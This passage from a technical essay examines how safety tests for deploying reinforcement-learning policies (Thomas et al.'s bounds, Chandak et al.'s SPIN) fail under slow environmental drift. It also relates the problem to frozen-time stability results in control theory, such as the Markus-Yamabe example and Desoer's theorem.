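Thomas and colleagues offer three ways to turn the weighted returns into a lower bound. A concentration inequality, which they had introduced in *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015), needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution but requires the most data. A t-test assumes that the average is normally distributed. A bootstrap repeatedly redraws from the recorded episodes to see how much the average varies. In 100,000 trials on skewed artificial data, the inequality's bound was never wrong, and the bootstrap's was wrong about 5% of the time, as intended.

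The amount of data a test needs depends on the problem. On Mountain Car, a standard task in which a weak engine must get a car out of a valley, the inequality supported a better policy after 900 episodes. *Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration* (2020) reports that a tight bound from the same inequality can require up to 10 million episodes. Engineers therefore have a strong incentive to use every old episode available.

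### Where the test assumes stationarity

All three bounds assume that the weighted returns from every episode have the same expected value. In a changing environment, the weighted return from episode $i$ estimates $\rho(\pi,i)$, the policy's performance in that episode. The average over $k$ episodes therefore estimates the policy's average past performance. The lower bound may be valid for that average, but the safety guarantee is about a future episode, $k+\delta$.

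Thomas and colleagues knew about this limitation. They write that if the model of the environment is not exact, their "probabilistic guarantees are only approximate", and they tell practitioners to be aware of the risk. They also suggest that in a changing environment, falsely assuming stationarity may matter more than falsely assuming normality. Their example of a precaution is daily retraining, which companies often do with their advertising policies.

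Daily retraining does not help the test if the test data remain old. Thomas and colleagues describe two versions of their algorithm for repeated use. One discards its test episodes each time it accepts a new policy, while the other keeps them all. They recommend the second because more data gives tighter bounds. This is sensible in a stationary environment, but under drift the test relies on increasingly old data.

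### How much drift it takes

A simplified test based only on the gap between the two policies shows how large the error can be. Let $\Delta_i$ be the new policy's advantage over the reference policy in episode $i$. Each episode gives an estimate of $\Delta_i$ with independent noise of standard deviation $s$. The test approves the new policy if the average estimate over $k$ episodes exceeds a margin of $zs/\sqrt{k}$, where $z = 1.645$ for a 5% error rate.

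Now suppose that the advantage shrinks by $\eta$ per episode. Measured from the latest episode, $k$, the true values are as follows:

- The advantage in episode $i$ was $\Delta_k + \eta(k-i)$.
- The average over all $k$ episodes is $\Delta_k + \eta(k-1)/2$, because the episodes are on average $(k-1)/2$ episodes old.
- The advantage in episode $k+\delta$ will be $\Delta_k - \eta\delta$.

The average therefore overstates the future advantage by about

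$$\eta\left(\frac{k}{2} + \delta\right)$$

If this exceeds the margin, a new policy that will have no advantage at all in episode $k+\delta$ passes more than half the time. When $\delta$ is small compared with $k$, this happens once the drift exceeds

$$\eta_{\text{crit}} \approx \frac{2zs}{k^{3/2}}$$

The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes, while the overstatement grows in proportion to that number. More data of the same age range would make the test more accurate, but a longer record also reaches further into the past. With $s = 1$, the results are as follows:

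| Episodes averaged | Margin | Critical drift per episode | Chance of approval at a drift of 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.0033 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.052 | 0.0001 | 7% |
| 10,000 | 0.016 | 0.0000033 | over 99.9% |

The last column is for a policy that has just lost its advantage and is about to fall behind. With 100 episodes, the test approves it at the intended error rate, but with 10,000 the same drift makes approval almost certain.

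The stricter rule with two separate bounds does not remove the problem. If the two estimates are independent and equally noisy, the margin grows to about $2.77s/\sqrt{k}$. This raises the critical drift by a factor of 1.7, but the critical drift still shrinks in proportion to $k^{-3/2}$.

The approved policy may be only slightly worse at first. With 10,000 episodes and a drift of 0.00001 per episode, the average overstates the advantage by 0.05. A policy that is 0.034 worse than the reference then passes about half the time, and one that is much worse rarely passes. The test's error rate therefore exceeds the promised 5%, and the loss grows if the drift continues, although someone who cares only about the next episode may reasonably ignore a loss this small.

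Suppose the new policy starts with an advantage of 0.1 over the reference policy, and this advantage falls by 0.00001 per episode. The new policy becomes worse than the reference after 10,000 episodes, but its average advantage over the whole record stays positive until episode 20,000. A test on the whole record would approve it more often than not until about episode 17,500, when the new policy is 0.075 worse than the reference.

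The engineer could use only recent data. At this drift rate, a test on the last 740 episodes would have an error rate of about 6%. However, the new policy would then need an advantage of about 0.06 to have an even chance of passing, compared with 0.016 in a stationary environment with 10,000 usable episodes. As with a learner's data window, the right number of episodes depends on the drift rate, which the engineer may not know.

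### When drift reverses the order of two policies

This failure occurs only when the new policy's advantage shrinks over time. If the advantage grows, the average understates it, so the test may reject a good policy but is less likely to approve a bad one.

Drift that affects both policies equally does not change the gap between them, but it can still lead a test with a fixed minimum to approve a worse policy. Suppose the reference policy's performance was 0.6 when the engineer set the minimum at that value, and changing conditions then raise every policy's performance by 0.0005 per episode. After 400 episodes, the reference policy's performance is 0.8. A candidate that was always 0.05 worse has averaged about 0.65 over those episodes, so it can pass the test.

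Insulin dosing shows how the ranking of two policies can reverse. In the earlier example, the reference policy prescribes two units at a glucose reading of 220, which is correct when one unit lowers glucose by 50. Suppose the effect of a unit rises by 0.1 per day, reaching 80 on day 300, then falls back at the same rate. Suppose also that the candidate policy prescribes the dose that suits the average effect so far.

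On day 300, the average effect is 65 and the candidate prescribes 1.54 units. This brings the reading down to 97, while the reference policy brings it down to 60. The test correctly approves the candidate. Even an outdated candidate can therefore be an improvement if conditions keep drifting away from those for which the doctor chose the reference policy.

On day 550, the average effect of a unit is 66 and the candidate prescribes 1.51 units. Over the whole record, this dose would have missed the target of 120 by an average of about 11, compared with 32 for the reference policy, so the candidate easily passes the safety test. But the effect of a unit has now fallen to 55, so the reference policy brings the reading to 110 and the candidate leaves it at 137. By day 600, the reference policy meets the target exactly again, while the candidate leaves the reading at 144. Both problems that Chandak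 and colleagues simulated involve cycles of this kind.

### Why fast oscillation leads to refusal

If conditions swing back and forth quickly, the test is less likely to approve a worse policy. Suppose the new policy's advantage swings between 1 and −1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the test uses 100 episodes. In the slow case below, the test takes place just as the advantage falls to zero.

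| | Cycle of 10 episodes | Cycle of 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Average advantage over the record | 0 | 0.30 |
| Standard deviation of single estimates | 1.22 | 1.01 |
| Margin | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Chance of approval | 2% | 91% |

In the fast case, the record contains ten complete cycles, so the good and bad periods cancel out. The swings also look like extra noise, which widens the confidence interval. In the slow case, the record covers only a tenth of a cycle, all from a period when the new policy was ahead. Its advantage changed too little in that time to widen the interval much.

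Chandak and colleagues say their stationary test is safer under fast change because its intervals are wider, so it keeps the reference policy more often. In this example, the cancellation matters more, since the chance of approval in the fast case would be only 5% even without the extra width. The extra width accounts for part of the safety, but it does so by making the test approve fewer policies of any kind, including good ones. If the new policy had a lasting advantage of 0.2 on top of the fast swings, the extra width would lower its chance of passing from 64% to 49%.

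### Testing a forecast instead of an average

Chandak and colleagues propose an alternative called SPIN (Safe Policy Improvement for Non-stationary settings). It still has separate search and test steps, but it compares forecasts of the two policies' future performance instead of their past averages.

Suppose a new policy's estimated performance over five episodes was 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, while the reference policy's was 0.6 throughout. The new policy has the higher average, 0.7, but a straight line fitted to its results predicts 0.4 for the next episode. If both tests ignored uncertainty, a test that compares averages would approve the new policy, and a test that compares forecasts would reject it.

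To obtain a forecast, SPIN first estimates how the policy would have performed in each past episode. It uses per-decision importance sampling, which weights each reward only by the actions taken up to that point, so that later actions do not add unnecessary noise. It then fits a curve through these estimates by least squares and extends it to the future:

$$\hat\rho(\pi,k+\delta) = \phi(k+\delta)\,(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^\top Y$$

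Here $Y$ is the list of past estimates. The basis functions $\phi(i)$ turn the episode number $i$ into a set of values, such as sines and cosines of different frequencies, that the method uses to build the curve. $\Phi$ is the table of these values for all past episodes. If $\phi$ contains only the number 1, the curve is the horizontal line used in the stationary test.

SPIN obtains a confidence interval for the forecast with a method from statistics called the wild bootstrap:

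1. It fits the curve and records how far each episode's estimate lies from it.
2. For each episode, it keeps or reverses the sign of this error with equal probability.
3. It adds the resulting errors to the curve to create an artificial record. If the curve is at 0.60 and the original estimate was 0.65, the artificial estimate is either 0.65 or 0.55.
4. It fits a new curve to the artificial record, makes a new forecast, and divides the difference between the new and original forecasts by the new forecast's estimated standard error.
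5. It repeats this with new random signs, 500 times for each safety test in the experiments.
6. It uses the spread of the 500 results to set the bounds. For the lower bound, it multiplies their 97.5th percentile by the original forecast's standard error and subtracts the product from the original forecast.

SPIN deploys the new policy if the lower bound on that policy's forecast performance exceeds the upper bound on the reference policy's. If a policy will run for several episodes before the next update, SPIN forecasts its average performance over those episodes.

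Chandak and colleagues chose the wild bootstrap because it keeps each error with its own episode. Importance sampling makes some estimates much noisier than others, and a method that moved errors between episodes would treat all the estimates as equally noisy. Another common method, which resamples blocks of consecutive episodes, assumes that the process is stationary.

Forecasting a trend requires more data than estimating an average. For a straight-line fit with equal noise in every episode, the standard error of a forecast just after the record ends is about twice that of the average, so the test needs about four times as many episodes for the same margin. For a forecast as far ahead as the record is long, the standard error is about 5.3 times that of the average. If the environment is stationary, an engineer who uses SPIN will therefore miss some improvements that the simpler test would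 have approved.

### What SPIN assumes

SPIN replaces the stationarity assumption with several weaker ones, including that the change comes from outside the agent and that each policy's performance varies smoothly. It therefore does not cover a robot whose performance drops suddenly after physical damage.

The basis functions must be able to describe both the past and the future trend. With a fixed number of sines and cosines, performance must follow a lasting pattern, such as a yearly cycle. If the curve has the wrong shape, its forecast can be too optimistic, just as a horizontal line's can. Chandak and colleagues recommend statistical checks of how well the curve fits, but a good fit to past data does not prove that the pattern will continue. They also assume that the random variation around the trend is independent from one episode to the next. An illness that affects a patient's glucose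 for a week would violate this assumption.

Importance sampling also requires that the log contain the probability of each action, and that the policies that produced the data gave every action at least some minimum probability. A doctor's fixed prescription does not meet the second requirement, because it provides no data on what other doses would have done. SPIN's search rewards policies for keeping some randomness so that later estimates remain possible. If the engineer has to estimate missing probabilities, the results may be biased and unsafe deployments may become more common.

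Even if all these conditions hold, Chandak and colleagues prove only that the interval's error rate approaches the intended value as the number of episodes goes to infinity. The proof covers a single interval and does not bound the error rate for a record of, say, 200 episodes. SPIN also reuses old test data in later tests to get tighter intervals, although strictly independent tests would need new data each time. Because the theory cannot establish how often SPIN would deploy a worse policy in practice, Chandak and colleagues measured this in simulations.

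## The 2020 experiment that varied the speed of change

Chandak and colleagues based their remark about a "popular misconception" on two simulated tasks. In each task, they compared SPIN with a stationary safety test at four speeds of change.

### The two tasks

In the first task, a recommender system shows products to a simulated user whose interests change with the seasons, so the reward for showing each product rises and falls in a cycle. The reference policy imitates an expert's initial set-up by showing each product with a probability proportional to its reward in the first episode. If three products had rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, it would show them 50%, 33% and 17% of the time.

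The second task is the insulin problem. It uses an open-source version of a diabetes simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved. To make the patient's body change, Chandak and colleagues moved parameters such as insulin sensitivity and the rate of glucose absorption back and forth between two of the simulator's known configurations. The policy sets the dose before each meal with a formula that people with diabetes use themselves:

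$$\text{dose} = \frac{\text{current glucose} - \text{target glucose}}{CF} + \frac{\text{meal size}}{CR}$$

Here $CF$ is how far one unit of insulin lowers glucose, and $CR$ is how much food one unit covers. With a target of 120, a $CF$ of 50 and a $CR$ of 10 grams, a patient whose glucose is 220 before a 60-gram meal takes 2 + 6 = 8 units. The agent must tune $CF$ and $CR$. The reference policy uses values close to the best ones for the patient's body at the start.

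At speed 0 nothing changes, and speeds 1, 2 and 3 are successively faster. The paper does not state how many episodes a cycle takes at each speed, so speed 1 can be called slow only in comparison with speeds 2 and 3.

### How a run works

Each run starts with the reference policy. After every two, four, six or eight episodes, depending on the settings, the algorithm adds the new episodes to its record, searches for a candidate and tests it. If the candidate fails, the system goes back to the reference policy, even if it was using an earlier candidate. A bad policy therefore stays in use for at most eight episodes, unless the next test approves it again or approves another bad one. Chandak's doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Problems* (2022), lists the algorithm's steps in full. An example run in the thesis lasts about 2,000 episodes, enough for 250 to 1,000 tests.

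Besides the number of episodes between tests, a user has to choose how long to search for a candidate and how strongly to reward randomness in it. Chandak and colleagues tried 1,000 combinations of settings per algorithm, speed and task. They averaged over all of them instead of looking for the best, because the best result shows what an algorithm can achieve, not what it is likely to. They ran each combination ten times on the recommender and once on the slower diabetes simulator, which made 88,000 runs in total for the two main algorithms. The permitted failure rate was 5% throughout.

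SPIN's user must also choose how many sines and cosines to build its curves from. Chandak and colleagues varied this number so that some curves could not match the true trend exactly, as would often happen in practice.

### Results for the recommender

The table shows how often each method used a policy that was worse than the reference policy at that time, and its average gain over the reference policy. The paper normalises the gains, so they are useful mainly for comparing methods.

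| Measure | Method | Speed 0 | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe deployments | Stationary test | 0.0% | 19.8% | 15.3% | 11.9% |
| | SPIN | 0.0% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
| | Forecasts, no safety test | 9.4% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 38.6% |
| Gain | Stationary test | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| | SPIN | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| | Forecasts, no safety test | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

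When nothing changed, the stationary test never failed and gained more than SPIN, which has to allow for trends even where there are none. At speed 1, the stationary test's failure rate was almost four times the permitted limit, and it gained less than half as much as SPIN. Its failure rate fell by 40% between speeds 1 and 3 but was still more than twice the limit.

SPIN's failure rate instead rose with speed, slightly exceeding 5% at speeds 2 and 3. Slow change was therefore less safe than fast change only under the test that does not account for change.

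The perfect record at speed 0 is partly because the task was easy. The stationary test's gain of 0.85 suggests that the reference policy left a lot of room for improvement, although Chandak and colleagues call it near-optimal for the starting environment. In the example with three products, the reference policy earns 0.70 on average, while always showing the best product earns 0.90. Most candidates were probably real improvements, since even the method without a safety test used a worse policy only 9.4% of the time.

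Chandak and colleagues also checked whether SPIN's results depended on its design. The standard version uses half of the data to search for a candidate and half to test it. They tried using a quarter or three quarters for the test, and searching for the policy with the best forecast instead of the one with the highest lower bound. None of these changes moved the failure rate by more than 1.3 percentage points at any speed. They say that a small test set reduces the gain by making the test harder to pass. This fits the results at speeds 1 to 3, but at speed 0 the smallest gain, 0.48, came from the version with the largest test set, which left the least data for the search. They tried only one design of the stationary test.

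### Results for diabetes

The paper gives the diabetes results only as a chart and a short description. The stationary test again failed much more than 5% of the time at the slower speeds, while SPIN's failure rate stayed close to 5%. Both methods improved on the doctor's prescription by similar amounts. According to Chandak and colleagues, the stationary test sometimes deployed better policies than SPIN, but it also deployed policies worse than the prescription, which cancelled out this advantage.

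The failure rates are less certain here than for the recommender because nobody knows the exact performance of a policy in the diabetes simulator. Chandak and colleagues could only observe returns, which vary by chance. For each episode, they compared the average return of the new policies in use with that of the reference policy, and multiplied the result by how often a new policy was in use. This appears to classify all the new policies in an episode together. For example, if 30% of runs used a new policy, all 30% would count as unsafe if their average return was slightly below the reference policy's, including any that were better, and none would count if it was slightly above.

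### Why fast change led to fewer failures

Chandak and colleagues attribute the pattern to wider confidence intervals under fast change, which make the stationary test keep the reference policy more often. They conclude that slow changes can be "more deceptive" than fast ones.

The results from the method without a safety test fit this explanation. That method used a worse policy 38–40% of the time at all three speeds above zero, so faster change did not noticeably improve the candidates. The stationary method's decline from 19.8% to 11.9% therefore probably comes from its safety test. The comparison is not exact, because the method without a test chose candidates by forecast and the stationary method chose them by past averages.

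However, the paper reports neither the width of the intervals nor how often each test approved a candidate. The failure rate combines two quantities:

$$\Pr(\text{unsafe}) = \Pr(\text{new policy in use}) \times \Pr(\text{worse} \mid \text{new policy in use})$$

Very different values of these can produce nearly the same failure rates:

| | Speed 1 | Speed 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **If the test approves less often** | | |
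| New policy in use | 40% | 24% |
| Chance that it is worse | 50% | 50% |
| Failure rate | 20% | 12% |
| **If the approved policies are better** | | |
| New policy in use | 80% | 80% |
| Chance that it is worse | 25% | 15% |
| Failure rate | 20% | 12% |

The upper half of the table matches the explanation by Chandak and colleagues. In that half, fast change makes a patient less likely to be moved to a new policy, but a patient who has just been moved is no safer, because the new policy is as likely as before to be worse than the doctor's. In the lower half, fast change makes an approved policy less likely to be worse than the doctor's. The stationary test's smaller gain at speed 3 is consistent with fewer approvals, but it could also mean that the approved policies improved less on the reference policy.

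Even if the test did approve fewer candidates, that may be mainly because good and bad periods cancel out over complete cycles, as in the earlier example of fast oscillation. The published numbers are not enough to separate this from the effect of wider intervals.

### Speeds between 0 and 1

The stationary test's failure rate rose from zero at speed 0 to 19.8% at speed 1, but Chandak and colleagues tested no speeds in between. In a run of fixed length, a slow enough change has almost no effect before the run ends, so the test should be nearly as safe as at speed 0.

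A simplified example shows how the failure rate can rise and then fall. Suppose that the reference policy suits the conditions at the start of a cycle and the candidate suits those halfway through. The candidate's advantage is −1 at the start, 0 after a quarter of the cycle, 1 halfway through, 0 again after three quarters and −1 at the end. Each episode gives an estimate of the advantage with a standard deviation of 1. The test approves the candidate whenever its average advantage over all $k$ episodes so far exceeds $1.645/\sqrt{k}$, the 5% margin used earlier. Ignoring luck in the estimates, a run of 2,000 episodes then gives these results:

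| Length of a cycle in episodes | Cycles in the run | Time with a worse policy in use |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 0% |
| 4,000 | 0.5 | 0% |
| 2,000 | 1 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 19% |
| 500 | 4 | 12% |
| 250 | 8 | 3% |
| 100 | 20 | 0.3% |

With a cycle of 2,000 episodes, the candidate first passes the test at about episode 1,050. It loses its advantage at episode 1,500 but keeps passing until about episode 1,930, because its average over the whole record is still high enough. With a cycle of 4,000 episodes, the run ends before the candidate's average becomes positive, so it never passes. With a cycle of 100 episodes, the good and bad periods cancel out almost from the start.

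The percentages happen to resemble those for the recommender, but the sizes of the swings and the noise are invented, so only the shape of the curve is informative. Slowing the change makes it more dangerous only up to a point, about one cycle per run in this example, and slowing it further makes it safer again. The total loss before a change detector raises an alarm has a similar peak. In the recommender experiment, the peak must lie between speeds 0 and 2, but the data don't show how high it is.

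The peak also depends on the length of the run. The cycle of 4,000 episodes does no harm in a run of 2,000 episodes, but in a run of 20,000 it causes the system to put a worse policy into use about 21% of the time. Whether a change is slow enough to ignore therefore depends on how long the system will run and keep adding to the same record. A team that runs its system for a few months and sees no failures has not shown that the test will remain safe for several years.

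All the failures in this example happen in the last quarter of a cycle, when conditions return to those that suit the reference policy. A worn motor does not recover like this, and, as in the insulin example, even an outdated candidate can be an improvement while conditions keep moving away from the starting point. Both tasks in the experiment are cyclical, so its results provide little evidence about drift in one direction.

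### Frequent failures and small losses

The failure rate counts a policy slightly worse than the reference policy the same as a disastrous one. The paper does not report how much worse the unsafe policies were. If slow change leads to many small losses and fast change to fewer large ones, ranking the speeds by total harm could reverse their order.

The average gains are weak evidence for this. The stationary test had a positive gain at every speed, so on average the simulated user was better off than under the reference policy. Of the three speeds above zero, speed 1 had the most failures but also the largest gain, 0.12 compared with 0.07. However, SPIN's gain was also largest at speed 1, perhaps because slow change leaves more room for improvement. The stationary test gained 43% as much as SPIN at speed 1, 33% at speed 2 and 39% at speed 3, with no clear trend.

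At speed 3, the method without a safety test used a worse policy 38.6% of the time, yet its average gain was 0.19, compared with 0.18 for SPIN. A shop that only wants to increase its total revenue would have little reason to prefer SPIN at that speed, but a doctor would, because one patient's improvement does not make up for another patient's treatment getting worse. The doctor would still want to know whether "worse" means a glucose reading a few points off target or one that puts the patient in hospital.

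### What the comparison left out

Chandak and colleagues suggest that slow changes may endanger safety because they are harder for an algorithm to identify. The experiment does not test this, because the stationary algorithm averages its estimates without checking them for a trend, and so fails to identify fast changes as well as slow ones. Its failures show what can happen when nobody looks for drift, but not that someone looking for it would have missed it.

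A standard test of how well a curve fits the data might have revealed the seasonal pattern. In a blog post about the paper, Chandak and colleagues ask whether such tests could be used to choose a better curve, or to warn the user when performance does not change smoothly. The same kind of test could compare SPIN's curve with the stationary test's horizontal line and warn the user that the environment is changing.

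The experiment also lacks a stationary test that uses only recent episodes, the simplest way to deal with slow drift. In the example with a cycle of 2,000 episodes, the candidate would pass a test on the last 100 episodes from about episode 600 until just before episode 1,500, when it loses its advantage. It would be deployed earlier than with a test on the whole record, and withdrawn in time. The window still has to suit the speed of the change, but it can be long when the change is slow. Some of the failures that Chandak and colleagues found may therefore come from keeping all the old data rather than from treating the environment as fixed over a short period.

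The choice of tasks probably helped SPIN, because its curves consist of sines and cosines and both environments change in cycles. This advantage is smaller for diabetes, where the simulated body responds to its changing parameters in a complicated way, so a policy's performance may not follow a simple wave. Chandak and colleagues warn that real-world change may look different from change in their simulations, and they advise caution in quoting the results.

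### Reviews and later experiments

The claim about slow change seems to have received little scrutiny before publication. None of the four NeurIPS reviewers of the paper by Chandak and colleagues discussed the claim. One asked for tests of SPIN's separate parts and for a comparison with a method that allows for change but has no safety test, and the published table contains both. Another questioned how many real problems change as smoothly as SPIN requires.

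Chandak repeats the experiment's results and conclusion in his thesis, without adding new speeds. Another chapter also varies the speed of change, in a recommender with five products, a goal-reaching task, and the diabetes simulator. It measures the regret of algorithms that keep learning, so its results are evidence about whether a learner can keep up with change, not whether a safety test stays valid.

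The 2023 paper by Chandak and colleagues provides a closer comparison. They tried to predict a policy's future performance from old data, again using the diabetes simulator with oscillating body parameters, along with a walking or running robot, a car whose engine weakens with use, and a fleet of air ambulances. They ran 30 trials for each method at each speed of change. One method ignored change, as the stationary test does. It worked well when nothing changed, but its predictions became more biased as the speed increased.

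Slow change harmed predictions less than fast change did, which fits the common belief. This is consistent with the 2020 result because a bad prediction leads to an unsafe deployment only if the policy passes the test, and very few policies may pass under fast change. Someone who uses the prediction directly, for example to decide how many ambulances to buy, has no test to protect them and should worry more about fast change.

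A limited search found no later paper that repeats the 2020 safety test, whether at other speeds, with drift in one direction, or with a window of recent data. So the evidence that slow change can make a safety test less reliable than fast change still comes from the original simulations and the mathematics of averaging old data.

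## When a slow change leads to a sudden failure

SPIN assumes that a policy's performance changes smoothly, and the belief that slow change is harmless relies on a similar idea, that gradual causes have gradual effects. A car with slowly wearing tyres is a counterexample. Suppose that its driving policy brakes as hard as the tyres allow when the car is 50 metres from an obstacle and travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour). The distance it needs to stop is

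$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

where $v$ is the speed, $g$ is 9.81 metres per second squared, and $\mu$ is the friction coefficient, a measure of the grip between tyres and road. To stop within 50 metres, the car needs a $\mu$ of about 0.408. Suppose that $\mu$ starts at 0.8 and falls by 0.001 a day, and that the car makes one such stop every day:

| Day | Friction | Stopping distance (m) | Distance to spare (m) | Speed of impact (m/s) |
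|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 25.5 | 24.5 | – |
| 200 | 0.600 | 34.0 | 16.0 | – |
| 300 | 0.500 | 40.8 | 9.2 | – |
| 392 | 0.408 | 49.97 | 0.03 | – |
| 393 | 0.407 | 50.1 | none | 0.9 |
| 420 | 0.380 | 53.7 | none | 5.2 |
| 500 | 0.300 | 68.0 | none | 10.3 |

The car stops safely for 392 days and then crashes every day. How sudden the failure is depends partly on the measure. The share of stops that end in a crash jumps from 0 to 100% overnight, while the speed of impact starts near zero and rises steeply.

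Random variation also makes the failure more gradual. If the grip varies from one stop to the next with a standard deviation of 0.02, the chance of a crash takes about 80 days to rise from 2% to 98%, and never rises by more than 2 percentage points in a day. Without this variation, even a tiny loss of grip shifts all the probability from one next state to another. The transition probabilities cannot change by more than that, so the continuity bound on expected return does not rule out a jump.

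### Watching the margin instead of the outcome

A monitor that records only whether the car crashed shows no sign of danger for 392 days, and each safe stop makes the car look safer. If the chance of a crash were constant, 392 safe stops would put it below 0.8% with 95% confidence, but the car is certain to crash on the next day. SPIN could not forecast the crash from these outcomes, because a curve fitted to 392 identical results is flat.

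Monitoring the stopping margin would reveal the trend long before the first crash. If each stop gives an estimate of the friction coefficient with a typical error of 0.05, the ideal change detector from the earlier calculation takes about 42 days to detect the drift.

Predicting the date of the first crash is harder. On day 200, an engineer might draw a straight line through the distances to spare on days 0 and 200. The line reaches zero on about day 577, six months too late, because each further loss of grip adds more to the stopping distance than the last. A straight line through the friction estimates gives the right day, so the engineer has to know which quantity changes at a steady rate.

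The policy can also hide the loss of margin. Suppose it brakes only as hard as necessary to stop after 45 metres. The stopping distance then stays at 45 metres for 346 days, although the brakes use 57% of the available grip at the start and all of it by the end. Someone who monitors only the distance has less than seven weeks to notice the decline before the first crash. Monitoring the share of the grip in use would give the full year's warning.

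### Stable at every moment but unstable overall

In the braking example, a test under one day's conditions would show whether the policy works on that day. Control theorists have known for decades that such tests can miss some failures, because a system that would be safe if conditions stopped changing at any moment can still fail when they keep changing.

Control engineers' standard model is the linear system $\dot{x} = A(t)\,x$, where $x$ lists the deviations from a target, such as the errors in a robot's position and speed, and $\dot{x}$ is their rate of change. The matrix $A(t)$ describes how the robot and its controller together change these deviations over time. To analyse the system at one moment, an engineer freezes $A$ at its current value and calculates its eigenvalues. If their real parts are all negative, the deviations in the frozen system eventually shrink to zero.

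Markus and Yamabe found a well-known example where this analysis gives the wrong answer:

$$A(t) = \begin{pmatrix} -1+\tfrac32\cos^2 t & 1-\tfrac32\sin t\cos t \\ -1-\tfrac32\sin t\cos t & -1+\tfrac32\sin^2 t \end{pmatrix}$$

The diagonal entries always add up to $-\tfrac12$ and the determinant is always $\tfrac12$. The eigenvalues therefore solve $\lambda^2 + \tfrac12\lambda + \tfrac12 = 0$, which gives $\lambda = (-1 \pm i\sqrt7)/4$. Their real part is $-\tfrac14$ at every moment, so every frozen system is stable. But one solution of the changing system is

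$$x(t) = e^{t/2}\begin{pmatrix} -\cos t \\ \sin t \end{pmatrix}$$

Calculating $\dot{x}$ and $A(t)x$ separately confirms this, since both equal $e^{t/2}$ times the vector with entries $\sin t - \tfrac12\cos t$ and $\cos t + \tfrac12\sin t$. The deviation grows without limit.

Josić and Rosenbaum give a geometric explanation in *Unstable Solutions of Non-Autonomous Linear Differential Equations*. The matrix $A(t)$ is a fixed matrix rotated, in this case, by one radian per unit of time. In each frozen system, deviations in some directions grow at first and shrink only after they have turned into another direction. The rotation turns the direction of growth along with the deviation, so the deviation never starts to shrink. It grows 23-fold over one full turn, while in a frozen system it would decay to about a fifth in the same time, apart from oscillations.

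Josić and Rosenbaum also derive the range of rotation speeds that cause instability. For this matrix it runs from about 0.29 to 1.71 radians per unit of time. The same calculation gives the long-run growth rate, which is negative if deviations die out:

| Rotation speed | Long-run growth rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.25 |
| 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.3 | +0.02 |
| 0.5 | +0.31 |
| 1 | +0.50 |
| 1.5 | +0.31 |
| 2 | −0.25 |

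Slow rotation is safe, as the common belief suggests. Very fast rotation is also safe, because only the average of the matrix over a turn then affects the deviation. The danger is greatest at intermediate speeds, as it was for the safety test in a cyclical environment.

An engineer can sometimes rule out this kind of failure without knowing how fast the system changes. Josić and Rosenbaum point out that if deviations never grow in any frozen system, even briefly, then switching or rotating between these systems cannot make a deviation grow either. They also describe an example by Wu in which every frozen system is unstable, because one eigenvalue is always 2, but the rotating system is stable.

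### How slow is slow enough

Desoer (1969), in *Slowly varying system ẋ = A(t)x*, wrote that one would intuitively expect a system to be stable if all its frozen versions are. He credited Rosenbrock with a proof that this holds when the system changes slowly enough, and added an explicit speed limit. Gao, Liberzon and colleagues (2018), in *Unified stability criteria for slowly time-varying and switched linear systems*, state the theorem with these conditions:

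- The size of $A(t)$ stays below some fixed limit.
- The real parts of all its eigenvalues stay below some fixed negative number at all times.
- $A(t)$ changes smoothly, and its rate of change never exceeds the limit below.

$$\|\dot{A}(t)\| \le \frac{4\lambda^2}{3c^4}$$

The numbers $\lambda$ and $c$ describe how the frozen systems recover from a disturbance. After a time $s$, a deviation in any of these systems is at most $c\,e^{-\lambda s}$ times its original size. A large $\lambda$ means fast recovery, and a large $c$ means deviations may grow a lot before they shrink.

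For Markus and Yamabe's matrix, the limit is about 0.0017 and the actual rate of change is 1.5, so the theorem doesn't apply and the example doesn't contradict it. The theorem guarantees stability only up to a rotation speed of about 0.0012, and instability begins at a speed roughly 250 times higher. A later condition, from *Exponential stability of time-varying linear systems* (Hill and Ilchmann, 2009), raises the guaranteed speed to about 0.023, which is still 13 times slower than the speed at which instability begins.

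In both conditions, "slow" means slow compared with the system's recovery. Because $\lambda$ appears squared, a system that recovers ten times more slowly can tolerate only a hundredth of the drift. For a robot arm with $\lambda = 1$ per second and $c = 2$, Desoer's limit is 0.083 per second squared. If wear changes the entries of $A$ by a total of 0.001 per second over a day, the drift is about seven million times slower than the limit.

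For such a robot, slow change is provably harmless as long as every frozen system stays stable with some margin. But slow drift does not guarantee this condition. In the braking example, friction also changes very slowly compared with the few seconds a stop takes, yet the car crashes on day 393 because the policy would fail even if conditions stayed fixed as they were that day.

When the drift is slow, the frozen analysis also predicts instability correctly. *Instability of slowly varying systems* (1972) proves that a system has solutions that grow without limit if it changes slowly enough, some of its eigenvalues have positive real parts, and the real parts of all its eigenvalues stay away from zero.

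Two extensions bring Desoer's theorem closer to reinforcement learning. *Slowly varying discrete system xi+1=Aixi* (Desoer, 1970) proved a version for systems that move in separate steps, as an MDP does. Gao and colleagues replaced the limit on the speed of change with a limit on total variation, which is similar to a variation budget. Their version also allows sudden jumps, as long as the jumps and gradual changes together do not add up too quickly.

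### Controllers that work at every fixed setting

Engineers who use gain scheduling face this problem because they design each controller as if its operating condition were fixed. Shamma and Athans (1991) report in *Guaranteed Properties of Gain Scheduled Control for Linear Parameter-varying Plants* that the technique works in jet engines, submarines and aircraft, but that good designs at the fixed points don't guarantee any property of the whole system, including stability. Engineers therefore relied on extensive simulations. Shamma and Athans proved that stability and performance carry over to the whole system if the conditions change slowly enough, even when the engineer's model of the system is somewhat wrong.

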